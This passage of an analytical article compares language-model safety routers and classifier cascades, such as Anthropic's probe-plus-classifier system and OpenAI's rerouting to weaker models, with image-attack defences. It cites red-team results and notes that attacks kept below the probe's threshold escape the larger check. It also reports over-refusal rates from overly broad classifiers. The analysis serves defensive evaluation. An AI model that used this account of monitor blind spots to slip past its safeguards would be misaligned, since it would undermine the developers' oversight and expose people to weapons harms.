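| Vicuna | 38.29% | 2.36% | 2.79% | 5.75% | 22.88% | 6.75% |
| Falcon | 61.77% | 10.70% | 6.56% | 4.50% | 5.50% | 3.00% |

The second version improves on the first mainly by refusing fewer harmless requests. It blocks more attacks only on Falcon. The refusal counts are rough because they come from a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

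The 2024 paper reports a much lower refusal rate for MoGU on Vicuna, 2.05%. This is probably a misprint for 20.5%, since no whole number of refusals out of 800 gives 2.05%, but 164 gives exactly 20.5%, which would also fit the later measurement. The first MoGU therefore probably made Vicuna much less useful than its paper suggests.

A router trained on plain malicious requests recognised several existing jailbreaks, but neither paper reports an attack designed to fool the router.

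### Sending suspicious requests to a stronger check

The best-documented router in a commercial service belongs to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the model's internal activations during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score is

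0.55 · (probe's score) + 0.45 · (larger classifier's score)

and the system refuses if this is too high. Both classifiers learned from synthetic exchanges generated from written rules about what is harmful.

In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 escalations ended in a refusal. A false alarm usually only adds some computation, so the developer can set a low threshold, whereas an image router with so many false alarms would lose accuracy.

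Professional attackers, or red-teamers, tried to find one method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The table counts "high-risk" attacks, meaning those that drew answers to more than five questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Computation is shown relative to the previous generation.

| System | Computation | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused |
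|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks, so even the improvement over that generation could partly be luck. The test is still more demanding than a static attack, because people could adjust their prompts after each failure. Expert red-teamers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

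A cascade also misses any attack that its first stage doesn't flag. If an attacker keeps the probe's score below the threshold, the exchange never reaches the larger classifier.

### Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model

Some services send flagged requests to a less capable model, which limits the harm an attack can do. OpenAI introduced this for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a system card from February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers check for suspicious cybersecurity activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expects rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledges that legitimate work will sometimes trigger it.

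Anthropic's Claude Fable models use classifiers on every request. Claude Opus 5 answers most flagged biology requests and Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. At launch in June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that these switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified switches, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms, and it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifiers missed. One outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyberattack requests, but known techniques are an easier test than new ones.

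Anthropic deliberately made its first biology classifier too broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related switches by about 85% in tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no miss rate.

Safeguards can make a service less useful even when they don't cause outright refusals. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a benchmark of computer tasks with its normal safeguards and 60.9% with the lighter safeguards that Anthropic offers to approved users.

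Unlike the image routers discussed earlier, a service can also take a user's history into account. OpenAI runs extra checks on some GPT-5.6 requests before showing the response. If an account makes many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything from it. This makes it harder for an attacker to try hundreds of variations until one gets through, although they could spread the attempts over several accounts.

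### Where the comparison with images fails

Text attacks have no agreed equivalent of the perturbation budget. An attacker can rewrite every word of a request without changing its meaning, or reverse its meaning by adding "not". Researchers therefore cannot state robust accuracy at a given ε, and the theorem that links detectors to classifiers at half the distance has no obvious counterpart for text. Cunningham and colleagues instead count attempts, hours of work and successful attacks, all of which depend on the attackers' skill and motivation.

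Refusal also makes the specialist's job much easier, because a cautious language model can decline to answer, while an image specialist has to recover the correct label from a damaged image. A model that refuses everything is safe and needs no training on jailbreaks. The hard part is deciding when to use it, so good results for a language-model router are weak evidence that an image specialist can classify attacked images.

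The success of a jailbreak is also a matter of degree, because the answer has to be useful to the attacker, whereas an image attack succeeds once the label is wrong. Disguising a request can make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

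The right response to a prompt can depend on who sent it, whereas a photograph of a pelican has the same correct label even after an attack. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with similar work could come from a drug researcher or a poisoner, and a router cannot always distinguish them from the text. Both companies therefore also run programmes that give verified professionals less restricted access.
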